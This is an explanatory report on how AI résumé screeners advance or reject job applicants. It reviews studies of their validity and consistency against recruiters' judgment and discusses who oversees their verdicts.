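# AI Résumé Screening: How Models Advance or Reject Job Applicants, How They Fail, and Who Is Accountable

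## How a résumé screener advances or rejects an applicant

Résumé screening is the first sorting step in hiring, when an employer picks the applicants who will get an interview, or at least a closer look. For a long time, recruiters did this by reading the applications. Larger employers now collect applications in an applicant tracking system, a database that stores each application and records what stage it has reached. Software in or alongside that database does some of the sorting. This software can be as simple as a rule about work permits, but increasingly it includes a large language model, a program like the one behind ChatGPT, trained on enormous amounts of text to write a reply to the text a user gives it.

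A screener consists of a model, its instructions, the employer's rules and a cutoff, which is the score or rank below which an application goes no further. Its output about an applicant, called a verdict, can be a score, a rank, or simply "advance" or "reject". Usually a vendor builds the screener, and the employer adjusts it and uses it to hire. Two employers using the same model can therefore reject quite different people.

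### Why employers automate

A recruiter who spends one minute on each of 2,400 applications for an opening needs 40 hours, a full working week. A minute is little time to read a two-page résumé, and at three minutes each, the work takes three weeks.

Application volumes have also risen. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that people were submitting about 11,000 applications a minute through LinkedIn, over 45% more than a year before. In late 2025, for *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. Several blamed the increase on applicants' use of AI, saying that people who would once have ruled themselves out now apply anyway. One was baffled to find salespeople applying for a content editor's job. The number of applications pushed recruiters towards automatic filters, as did their bosses, at least one of whom had made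 using more AI a goal for every department.

It is less clear how much time the software saves. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes a trial on 64 real applicants for one Python programming job, in which an experienced recruiter needed 3.33 hours for each qualified applicant and the AI-assisted process needed about half that, 1.70 hours. Workday, a large vendor, lists a 57% cut in recruiters' screening time on its sales sheet for *HiredScore AI for Recruiting*, without explaining how it measured the cut. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed reported only marginal gains, partly because poor output made extra work.

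### How many employers do it

"90% of employers" is the figure that writers on AI résumé screening repeat most. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the share who "allegedly" rely on AI tools to filter and rank applicants. It probably comes from *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture based on a survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. More than 90% of the employers surveyed used their recruiting software to filter or rank applicants at the first stage. The survey, which predates ChatGPT, did not measure the use of AI, because it counted any recruiting software, including systems that only search for keywords.

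Newer figures are similar but measure different things. DeRose (2026), in *Workday’s AI lawsuit keeps spotlight on AI-powered recruiting*, cites the staffing company ManpowerGroup's figure that over 90% of companies use AI in "talent acquisition", which also includes writing job adverts and scheduling interviews. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* cites a figure from HireVue, which sells interviewing software, that seven in ten companies use AI in human resources and recruitment. Neither figure separates out employers that use a language model to judge each résumé. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without modifying them, but note that business secrecy prevents reliable statistics. As of 2026, most employers probably use AI somewhere in hiring, but nobody has published a good count of those who screen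 résumés with a language model.

### From upload to verdict

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tests screeners on 14 jobs. One is for a backend software engineer, who builds the parts of a program that run on a server. The employer requires applicants to have backend experience and three skills: REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data), SQL (a language for querying databases) and automated testing. It would also like them to know Docker, a tool for packaging software.

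When an applicant uploads a résumé, a parser extracts the text and sorts it into fields such as employers, dates and skills. Matching can't start until this succeeds. Workday's manual for its screening product HiredScore (2026) lists five file types that the parser accepts, and an applicant who sends any other type gets no grade. Greenhouse, another vendor, labels an applicant "Needs manual review" if its software cannot analyse the résumé. ADP, a payroll and hiring-software company, labels such an applicant "Not Available", the same label it gives to people who opted out of AI review (*Profile Relevance FAQ’s*, 2026). The applicant's chances then depend on whether a recruiter reviews the ungraded applications.

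The next step is knockout questions, which are questions on the application form where a wrong answer leads to rejection. They don't require AI. Tennessee's help page for job applicants, *Why did I get an email saying I met the qualifications*, explains that answering "No" to the minimum-qualifications question brings automatic rejection. Answering "Yes" brings an automatic email, after which a recruiter reviews the application and may still find the applicant unqualified. Kula's *Auto-rejection rules and knockout questions* (2026) describes the same mechanism for private employers, in which software compares answers with the recruiter's criteria and rejects applicants "without any manual review". The settings in Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications* also let an employer delay the rejection email by a chosen number of business days, so a delayed email doesn't show that a person read the application.

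If she passes, software compares her résumé with the job. The oldest kind of matching looks for keywords, so it misses "wrote database queries" if the rule asks for "SQL". Embeddings avoid this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a model computes from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, usually with cosine similarity, which multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the magnitudes of both lists. For toy lists of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. ADP uses embedding models to compute three closeness scores, for experience, past roles and skills. It weights them and turns the result into one of four ratings, from "excellent match" to "low match".

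Zhao and Wei (2026) review 40 representative works in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* and observe that production systems keep keyword search and hard filters while adding language models. A crude filter can therefore reject an applicant before a more sophisticated model evaluates the résumé.

A résumé screener typically gives a language model a prompt, or input text, containing instructions, the job description and the résumé. The model's reply contains the verdict. Employ's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes one such system. Employ, the vendor behind the hiring systems Lever, JazzHR and Jobvite, strips identifying details from the résumé and sends the rest to another company's model. Employ instructs the model in the prompt to act as a recruiter and to disregard age, race, gender and disability. The model returns a verdict of fit or no fit, with the applicant's strengths and some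 points to clarify. Employ does not use a formula or checklist. It generally does not notify customers when it switches to a different model, so two people who apply for the same job a month apart could get their verdicts from different models.

Some recruiters don't use a dedicated screening product. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues asks ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description, and calls the answer "a helpful tip".

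### Six ways to ask for a verdict

The decision interface is the form of judgment the model is prompted to give. Roy and colleagues compare six decision interfaces, each of which leaves a different share of the decision to the employer.

| Decision interface | What the model returns | What remains for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (binary) | Shortlist or reject | Whether to follow the verdict |
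| Grade (ordinal) | One of a few ordered categories, such as 1 to 5 | Which grades go forward |
| Score (scalar) | A number from 0 to 100 | Where to put the cutoff |
| Checklist (rubric) | For each requirement: evidence present, absent or unclear | How much each requirement counts, and the rule that combines them |
| Comparison of two (pairwise) | The stronger applicant, or a tie | Which pairs to compare, and how wins become a shortlist |
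| Ranking (listwise) | An order of several applicants | How many from the top go forward |

When a model returns only a yes or no, it sets the cutoff itself, and the employer can't see which rejected applicants came close. A score lets the employer choose the cutoff, but the employer then has to know what a 70 from that particular model means. In Roy and colleagues' tests, the best-fitting cutoffs ranged from 53 for one model to 73 for others.

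A checklist shows most clearly how a screener reaches its decision. Suppose the employer gives 3 points each for SQL and REST APIs, 2 for automated testing and 1 for Docker. The backend applicant, whose résumé has everything but testing, earns 7 of 9 points, or 78%, and is rejected by an 80% cutoff. If the employer lowers testing to 1 point, she earns 7 of 8, or 88%, and advances. Her résumé and the skills the model identifies in it are the same in both cases. The result changes because someone at the employer chose a different weight for testing, and that person can explain the choice.

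PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a commercial screener in which a language model extracts skills from the job description and the résumé, and fixed code computes the score. The model decides which skills the résumé gives evidence for and proposes how much each one matters. An employer who accepts those proposals without reading them therefore leaves most of the judgment to the model, even though, as the vendor stresses, it "does not calculate the match".

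Unlike the rest, comparisons and rankings make an applicant's verdict depend on who else applied. They suit an employer who wants only the ten best applicants, even if others are qualified. They can also force the model to choose between equally qualified applicants. Castleman and colleagues point out that many real systems don't let the model abstain, since a list of the top ten needs exactly ten names.

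The interface does not determine whether a person or the software makes the final decision. Roy and colleagues note that a yes-or-no verdict may need a person's approval, and a checklist may feed a rule that rejects applicants automatically.

### What current products can do without a person

LinkedIn made its Hiring Assistant, an addition to its recruiting service, available to all customers in September 2025, according to ERE Weekly. The assistant turns job descriptions and a recruiter's notes into a list of qualifications, matches them to LinkedIn profiles and helps write messages to the people it finds. LeadDev reports that it also connects to employers' applicant tracking systems, so it can review résumés from outside LinkedIn. Prashanthi Padmanabhan, a LinkedIn executive, told Computer Weekly that the assistant supplies evidence and the recruiter makes the final decision, and that the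 company does not let the assistant "make autonomous choices". But recruiters who use it review 62% fewer profiles and spend 48% less time reviewing applications, according to ZenML's *Building an AI Hiring Assistant with Agentic LLMs* (2025), a summary of LinkedIn's work.

Greenhouse's Talent Matching feature runs on models from OpenAI. The hiring team first writes a "calibration", a weighted list of skills, experience and job titles, and the software sorts applicants into categories from Strong to Limited. Greenhouse says the feature neither rejects nor advances anyone. Other software can do either by sending commands to Greenhouse. For example, Workato's *Greenhouse* connector includes a ready-made action that rejects an application and schedules the email. Whoever builds the connection decides what triggers that action. Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* leaves each employer to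 decide how people will oversee decisions and when they may override a match score.

Workday grades applicants from A ("meets or exceeds the basic requirements") to D (does not meet them). A recruiter can filter applicants by grade, select any number of them and change their status all at once. The recruiter can also change a grade and record the reason. In *AI in Hiring*, Trindel, Workday's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the company's AI is "not designed to automatically reject candidates". The manual is consistent with this in that a person has to click to change an applicant's status, but that person can reject a few hundred applicants at once without opening their résumés.

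The vendors of these three products say their AI matching does not reject anyone by itself. Fully automatic rejection is easiest to find in the simpler knockout rules.

### The applications nobody opens

A screener that only makes recommendations can still determine who gets rejected. Suppose the recruiter with 2,400 applications has five hours to review them. At one minute each, she can open 300, and if the software lists the highest grades first, she opens the 300 it graded highest. The other 2,100 applicants get the standard rejection email once the job is filled. No one chose that cutoff; it resulted from how much time she had. ADP emphasises that its ratings have no cutoff and that employers can see every application, but in this example the recruiter would still never open the application ranked 1,900th.

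An employer can still have a person review every application. 8th Light, a software consultancy that uses Greenhouse, promises applicants that a trained recruiter will do so however the AI groups them. These reviews take up the hours that the software was meant to save, and not every recruiter does them. One recruiter in Surati and colleagues' interviews said she doesn't "necessarily double-check" whom her company's AI filters out. Another moves applicants to interviews "almost blindly" if they are among the 15% that an AI agent approved, and still feels in control because she is the one responsible.

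An employer has almost no way to find out whether the screener is wrong about the applicants it ranks at the bottom. Interviews can reveal that an applicant who advanced is unqualified, but a qualified applicant who was rejected looks like any other rejected applicant in the employer's records. Suppose the screener advances 200 of the 2,400 applicants, and interviews show that 150 of them are qualified. Three in four looks respectable, but the screener could have missed 10 qualified people if the pool contained 160, or 90 if it contained 240. The employer can't tell which unless it reviews some of the applications the screener ranked at the bottom.

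The same gap makes a screener's track record hard to interpret. Workday recommends working through applicants by grade because those with top grades "are the most likely to reach the interview stage". If recruiters open the top grades first, that would be true even if the software assigned grades at random. (Workday also warns in the same passage that someone with a C or a D may be a great fit, such as an engineer with a lesser degree and fewer but more relevant years of experience.) The gap can also affect later grades. According to Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025), the vendor's grading AI uses the employer's own hiring practices. To the extent that those practices come from records of past hires, they contain no information about how rejected applicants would have done. Zhao and Wei describe a related problem in the works they reviewed, where data on what recruiters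 and applicants did mix up qualification with preference and exposure. A person nobody contacted may have been unsuitable, uninterested, or too far down the list.

Hiring records alone are therefore not enough to judge whether a screener picks the right people. Castleman and colleagues instead write pairs of résumés that are identical except that one has qualifications the other lacks, so they know the right choice before any model screens the pair.

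## Does the model pick the better-qualified applicant?

A screener is valid to the extent that its decisions depend only on job-relevant qualifications. Castleman and colleagues measure validity with their matched pairs of résumés.

### Pairs with a known answer

They start from two rules. If one applicant has every relevant qualification the other has and at least one more, a valid screener must prefer that applicant, which is called strict preference. If both have the same relevant qualifications, it must be indifferent between them. For the backend job, someone with REST APIs, SQL and automated testing should beat someone with only REST APIs and SQL. Two people with all three skills should tie, whatever their names or hobbies.

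The rules don't cover any other pair. If one applicant knows testing but not Docker, and another knows Docker but not testing, somebody has to decide which matters more. Most real pairs are probably like this. Suppose a job lists ten qualifications and each applicant has a 50% chance of having each one, independently of the others. One applicant then has every qualification the other has, plus at least one more, in only about 11% of pairs (2 × (0.75¹⁰ − 0.5¹⁰)). A screener could follow both rules perfectly and still judge nearly all the other pairs poorly.

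Each rule gives a measure that runs from 0 to 1:

Criterion validity = unequal pairs where the model picks the stronger applicant ÷ all unequal pairs

Discriminant validity = equal pairs where the model abstains ÷ all equal pairs

Neither means much alone. A model that always abstains has a perfect discriminant validity of 1 and a criterion validity of 0.

To make the pairs, the researchers collected 186 job descriptions from employers that advertise through Greenhouse, mostly for technology jobs. For each one, a language model wrote a base résumé that met every requirement and nothing more. The researchers then removed one, two or three required qualifications at random to make a weaker applicant, or added preferred ones to make a stronger applicant. For the equal pairs, they reworded the base résumé and gave the two copies different names, awards or memberships that hinted at race and gender.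 Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote a set of résumés, in case a model favours its own writing. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and threw out four.

### How nine models did

In this table, the ranges show the difference between the résumés that the two models wrote. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Model | Picked the stronger applicant, one qualification apart | Picked the stronger applicant, three apart | Abstained on equal pairs |
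|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average criterion validity of 0.96 (a coin toss would get 0.5). Most models were nearly perfect when the applicants differed by three qualifications but much worse when they differed by one. Castleman and colleagues suspect that small differences are common among applicants for competitive jobs, so the first column may matter most.

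Most of the errors were abstentions. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the weaker applicant in only about 3 of every 1,000 unequal pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did so in almost one in five. In a product that allows ties, abstentions mostly take up a recruiter's time.

Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent in the last column because it often abstains, including on about half of the pairs that were one qualification apart. Llama 3.1 8B has the opposite problem and nearly always picks someone, even when the applicants are equally qualified.

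These models are all from 2024 and 2025. The larger and newer ones did better, so today's leading models would probably do better still on the same pairs. Real résumés are harder, though. When the researchers edited software engineers' résumés from Reddit in the same way, criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.97 to 0.92 and GPT-5 from 0.94 to 0.87. The size of the drop is uncertain because they used only ten of these résumés.

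Some of the "errors" are also debatable. In one pair, the added qualification was a degree "or equivalent practical experience". One applicant had a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which counted as a mistake, but a recruiter could reasonably decide that the second applicant's work history was equivalent experience. In another pair, the stronger applicant's summary had gained a phrase about "technical curiosity and passion". Six of nine models abstained, and many recruiters would also disregard that phrase.

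Roy and colleagues, who built their résumés in much the same way, asked experts in the relevant fields to compare the original and edited versions. Even with the edits highlighted, only about 80% of the experts' 186 judgments agreed with the intended order. A model that scored 100% on such a test would match the intended order more often than the experts did.

### Scores, yes-or-no verdicts and checklists

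Castleman and colleagues asked the models only for comparisons. Roy and colleagues (November 2026) tested other ways of asking for a decision, using newer models. They chose 14 jobs in India, ranging from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, and wrote 15 résumés for each: a baseline with all the required qualifications, seven versions with one to three of them removed, and seven with one to three preferred qualifications added. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged each of the 210 résumés 20 times.

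The next table shows in how many of the 14 jobs the model's verdict got worse, on average, after the applicant lost required qualifications.

| Model | Yes or no, one removed | Yes or no, three removed | Score, one removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

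Scores are clearly more sensitive to missing qualifications than yes-or-no verdicts are. When Nemotron-3-Ultra gave yes-or-no verdicts, an applicant who lost three required qualifications was no less likely to be shortlisted in 12 of the 14 jobs. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of scores, because it counts any fall in the average score, even half a point, while a fall affects the applicant only if it takes her below the cutoff.

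For the backend job, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every version of the résumé every time it was asked for a yes or no, even though it scored the versions differently. The baseline résumé averaged 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without the three required skills (REST APIs, SQL and testing) and rose to 81.2 with three preferred skills added to the baseline. An employer with a cutoff of 60 would usually reject the applicant who lacks all three required skills, but an employer who asks the same model for a yes or no would advance her.

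The models also weight the requirements differently. Roy and colleagues estimate that losing SQL lowers the backend applicant's score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B and about 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Losing testing raises her DeepSeek score by about 2 points. The employer had listed both skills as required. An employer who asks for a single score leaves the weights to the model, and these may have little to do with what the employer wants.

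For each model, Roy and colleagues chose the score cutoff that best reproduced the model's own yes-or-no verdicts. These cutoffs ranged from 53 to 73, so a score of 65 means yes from MiniMax-M3, whose cutoff was 53, and no from GPT-OSS-120B, whose cutoff was 73. An employer that switches models but keeps its old cutoff has changed its hiring standard, perhaps without noticing. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, even the best cutoff matched the model's verdicts only about 80% of the time, with shortlisted and rejected résumés weighted equally. Even a closer match would be of limited use, because the verdicts respond so little to missing qualifications.

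Checklists should avoid much of this, provided the model reads the résumé correctly. All four models reliably detected added qualifications but were much less reliable at detecting missing ones. With three requirements removed, detection rates ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The applicant who has everything but testing should earn 7 of 9 points, just below the 80% cutoff. If the model wrongly ticks testing, she gets 9 of 9 and passes, and the employer has no reason to doubt any of the ticks. Employers who want to use a checklist should therefore first try it on résumés they know are missing some requirements.

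Comparisons and rankings had a different weakness, in that the result depended heavily on the order in which the model saw the résumés.

### What a 90% success rate does to a shortlist

In a pair test, one applicant in every unequal pair is stronger. Suitable applicants may be rare in a real pool, so the same error rate means something different there.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are suitable. A screener that correctly judges 90% of the suitable applicants and 90% of the unsuitable ones passes 90 of the 100 suitable applicants and 90 of the 900 unsuitable ones. Half of the 180 people on the shortlist are therefore unsuitable, and 10 suitable applicants never reach the recruiter.

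This is still far better than chance, since 180 names drawn at random would include only about 18 suitable people. But the share of the shortlist that is suitable also depends on who applies. If an easier application process brings in another 1,000 unsuitable people, the same screener passes 90 suitable applicants and 190 unsuitable ones, so under a third of the shortlist is suitable. The employer could raise the cutoff to shorten the list, but the screener would then reject more of the suitable applicants.

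### Do algorithms choose better than recruiters?

An error rate like that would be acceptable if recruiters did worse, and there is decent evidence that they often do, though most of it concerns older kinds of software, not language models.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a job test at 15 companies hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test, an online questionnaire, rated applicants green, yellow or red. After a workplace adopted it, new hires stayed just over 25% longer, in jobs where the median worker left after 99 days. Managers could overrule the test, and the more often a manager did so, the sooner that manager's hires tended to leave.

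The managers might have had information that the test didn't capture, so the researchers looked at cases where a manager hired a red applicant first and a green or yellow one from the same pool in a later month. The applicants who were initially passed over stayed 12–14% longer than the red ones. The managers also didn't seem to be giving up tenure to get faster workers, because overruling the test brought no sizeable gain in output per hour at companies that recorded it.

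That is good evidence against assuming that a person's override improves a hiring decision, but weaker evidence for résumé screeners. The work was simple and people did it alone, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs. The test's maker had also chosen its questions by checking which answers predicted earlier workers' job performance. A general-purpose model that an employer uses without adapting it has had no such check.

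*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) comes closer to résumé screening. It uses data on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, yet only 10% of those they interviewed were hired. The researchers trained two algorithms on the company's records. One picked the applicants most like those who had done well in the past, and an estimated 32% of its choices would have been hired. The other was also designed to learn from its choices, so between two applicants with the same predicted chance of being hired, it picked the one whose prediction was less certain. An estimated 27% of its choices would have been hired.

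The second algorithm partly addresses the problem of applications nobody opens, because it deliberately sends some unfamiliar applicants to interview and learns from the results. The choice of algorithm also affects diversity, since the first would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees by more than half and the second would have more than doubled it.

The 32% and 27% are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms would have picked. Li and colleagues inferred how those people would have done from similar applicants who did get interviews. This inference fails if recruiters can spot promising people in ways that the data don't capture. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could test for this. If recruiters had this ability, the strictest ones should have picked the best people, but their picks did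 no better than those of the lenient recruiters.

Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports an experiment in which a large company trained an algorithm to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews, then used it to override experienced screeners' decisions at random. The algorithm selected better than the human screeners and gave more interviews to applicants with nontraditional backgrounds, according to the summary by Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) in *Better Together*. Because the overrides were random, this is probably the strongest single piece of evidence for automated résumé screening.

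Aka and colleagues ran two newer trials themselves. Both involved language models, but for interviewing applicants. In the first, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether recruiters would see the AI's report or only the résumé and a keyword score. A hiring manager then held the final interview without knowing which group the applicant came from. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The second trial, with 34,493 applicants for a junior job, found a gap of 20 percentage points, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Two of the four authors work at micro1, which sells the interviewing system, and three-quarters of the people invited never completed the interview.

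The résumés in the second trial revealed little about applicants' skills. About 21% of the applicants who finished the interview had listed at least one required skill that they then showed no sign of having. Even a screener that reads résumés perfectly will accept such claims when they are false.

The researchers also trained software on past applicants to predict who would pass the final interview. For junior jobs, using only conventional information about the applicant and the role, it ranked a person who passed above a person who failed 62% of the time. Adding the AI interview raised this to 79%. The 62% is far below Claude Sonnet 4's 96% on artificial pairs. The two tests used different software and different people, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that noticing a missing qualification is much easier than predicting how a real applicant will do.

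Eightfold, which sells software that matches applicants to jobs, has compared its own product with general-purpose language models. The company has an interest in the result, so someone else needs to repeat the study. Castleman and colleagues also object that the study measured accuracy by agreement with past hiring decisions. If those decisions were poor, the screener that best copied them would still be rated the most accurate.

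These trials offer fair evidence that an algorithm trained on an employer's own results can beat a hurried recruiter. None of them tested whether a language model given a job description and a prompt can do the same.

### Why artificial résumés can't settle it

Employers want people who will do the job well, but a test with artificial résumés can't show whether a screener finds them, because the applicants don't exist. The researcher decides that a skill such as SQL matters, adds it to one résumé and checks whether the model responds to it. This doesn't measure whether people who list SQL are better backend engineers, so a screener that faithfully applied a badly chosen list of requirements would get a perfect score. Castleman and colleagues therefore call their test necessary but not sufficient, and Roy and colleagues say theirs does not establish that verdicts predict job performance.

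A failure on these tests is more informative than a pass. If a screener doesn't detect that three required skills have been removed from a résumé, an employer can know something is wrong without performance data.

Field studies mostly don't measure job performance either. Li and colleagues' main results measure whether applicants were hired, which depends on the company's opinion of them and whether they accept the offer. They had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. In that group, the people recruiters would have been most eager to interview were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating. Zhao and Wei describe a study of recruiters who used a recommendation system at the job site Jobindex for 17 months, across 41,390 jobs, but it gives no general estimate of the effect on job performance.

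A convincing study would have to advance some applicants at random, hide the screener's scores from interviewers and managers, and compare those scores with job performance a year or so later. That is expensive, and it means interviewing and hiring some people whom the screener rated poorly. Vendors have the most to gain from a good result, but a review that Castleman and colleagues cite found that only one of 18 companies selling hiring assessments had published validation studies of its models.

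## Why the same applicant can get different verdicts

If a screener advances an applicant on Monday and rejects her on Tuesday, and neither her résumé nor the job has changed, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. Average scores on a validity test can hide this inconsistency. Running the same input again, presenting the same facts differently, changing the résumé's position among the others, or changing the prompt or the model can all change a verdict while the applicant's qualifications stay the same.

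### Running the same résumé twice

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number for every token that could come next. Software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has the number zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

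pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

Suppose the model is about to write an applicant's score, the only possible tokens are "72" and "68", and the number it assigns to "72" is 0.4 higher than the number it assigns to "68". The software picks "72" about 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.2. At zero, it always takes the token with the highest number, so the applicant should get 72 every time.

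In practice, the same applicant may get different verdicts even when the model's temperature is set to zero. Anthropic warns in its software documentation that at this setting "the results will not be fully deterministic". Roy and colleagues set the temperature to zero and still ran every résumé 20 times to allow for differences between runs.

The differences start with rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the order changes between runs because providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch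 affects the order in which the chips add numbers. An applicant's score can therefore depend on how busy the server was. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the same batch can give the same output every time, but customers can't control which batch a request joins.

These rounding differences are tiny and change the output only when the top two tokens are nearly tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). But a model that writes a few paragraphs of reasoning before giving a score has many chances to hit a near tie, and one different word early on can lead to a different score. Employers that use Claude Sonnet 5 can't set the temperature at all, because the model ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

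In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) had 13 versions of eight free chatbots rate each of a set of fictitious résumés three times, on a scale from 1 to 100. Most were fairly steady. For 10 of the 13, at least three-quarters of the variation in scores came from differences between résumés rather than between runs. Still, 13 of the 39 combinations of chatbot and job showed a statistically significant shift between runs, when chance alone would produce about two. The largest shift was a 9.1-point drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for an underqualified applicant's résumé.

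Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the three most reliable models by Webster's main measure. That measure compares the noise with the spread of scores across résumés, so a model that spreads its scores widely can do well even if its score for the same résumé moves by nine points. Grok 3 often repeated its scores almost exactly, but that is little use for screening because it also gave nearly everyone the same score. For a job as a human resources manager, it gave 92 to an applicant from human resources, 92 to one who had managed a bank's call-centre team, and 89 to one from finance.

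### A few points either side of the cutoff

Suppose the backend applicant would average 72 over many runs, the cutoff is 70, and her scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Her chance of failing on any one run is the share of the curve below 70:

P(fail) = Φ((70 − 72) ÷ 5) = Φ(−0.4) ≈ 34%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Two runs give her different verdicts 2 × 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 45% of the time. An applicant who averages 85 is three standard deviations above the cutoff and fails about once in 740 runs.

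The standard deviation of 5 is only an illustration. If it were 2, the first applicant would fail 16% of the time. In either case, the noise changes verdicts almost only for people near the cutoff, so a screener can look stable across a whole pool while deciding the close cases largely by chance.

### The same facts, presented differently

A person checking whether an applicant has used SQL can look for that fact and ignore the surrounding prose. But a language model that gives a single score computes it from the whole text, with no separate step to remove the effects of length, tone or layout.

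Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured these effects. They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, an American database of jobs and the skills they need, and invented six applicants for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. That made 102 profiles. They then wrote each profile up in five ways:

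- an original résumé with bullet points;
- a wordier one that repeated the same facts;
- one with paragraphs in place of bullets;
- one with the smoother tone of AI-polished prose;
- one with the jumbled layout that can result when software extracts text from a file.

An automatic check threw out any version that lost a required fact or gained a skill, which left 505 of the 510 résumés.

The models scored every résumé separately. For each pair of applicants for the same job, Chen and Xiao recorded who scored higher, or a tie, first with both original résumés and then with both résumés rewritten in the same style. The flip rate is the share of these comparisons in which the result changed:

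Flip rate = comparisons where the rewritten pair gives a different result from the original pair ÷ all comparisons

Each model's results cover 1,000 comparisons. In the next table, validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger applicant scored higher. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough guide to its size.

| Model | Parameters | Validity | Flip rate |
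|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.781 | 29.6% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 billion | 0.644 | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 3.8 billion | 0.611 | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.576 | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.555 | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.551 | 28.5% |

Even the most valid model gave a different verdict in almost three comparisons out of ten. For Qwen2.5, the only model with a published breakdown by style, jumbled layout changed the verdict most often (47.2%), followed by AI polish (40.4%), paragraphs (38.0%) and wordiness (25.2%). Applicants have little control over jumbled layout because it depends on how the employer's parser handles their files.

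Two simple keyword-matching programs changed their verdicts only 4% and 5% of the time, because the rewrites kept most of the keywords. But in pairs where one applicant was stronger, they gave that applicant the higher score less than half the time, so their consistency is little reason to use them.

A flip can correct an error as well as introduce one. Chen and Xiao's formula also counts a tie that turns into a preference, so the 29.6% of decisions they say Llama 3.1 "reverses" may not all be reversals. About a fifth of the pairs were of applicants from the same tier, where any preference is arbitrary. Even if all of those had flipped, roughly 10 of the 29.6 percentage points would still come from pairs in which one applicant was better qualified. Chen and Xiao also don't report how often the result changed when a model scored the identical text twice, so run-to-run variation may explain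 some of the flips. Both résumés in a pair always changed style together, however. Style could matter more in a real pool, where one applicant's polished résumé competes with another's plain one.

The biggest limitation is that the models tested were open models from 2024 with 2 to 8 billion parameters, far weaker than what a large vendor would use today. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a current frontier model. The closest is a test by Castleman and colleagues that used reworded pairs of equally qualified résumés, which a model that ignores presentation should call ties. The three strongest models did so at least 95% of the time in software engineering, but GPT-5 fell to 84% on résumés for nurse practitioners, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 82% on software engineers' real résumés.

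Larger models therefore probably flip much less often than the ones Chen and Xiao tested. How much less is unknown, partly because calling two résumés a tie is easier than giving them the same score. A model given two matching résumés side by side may rate them a tie, but the same model might score them 72 and 69 if given each one separately.

### First or second in the prompt

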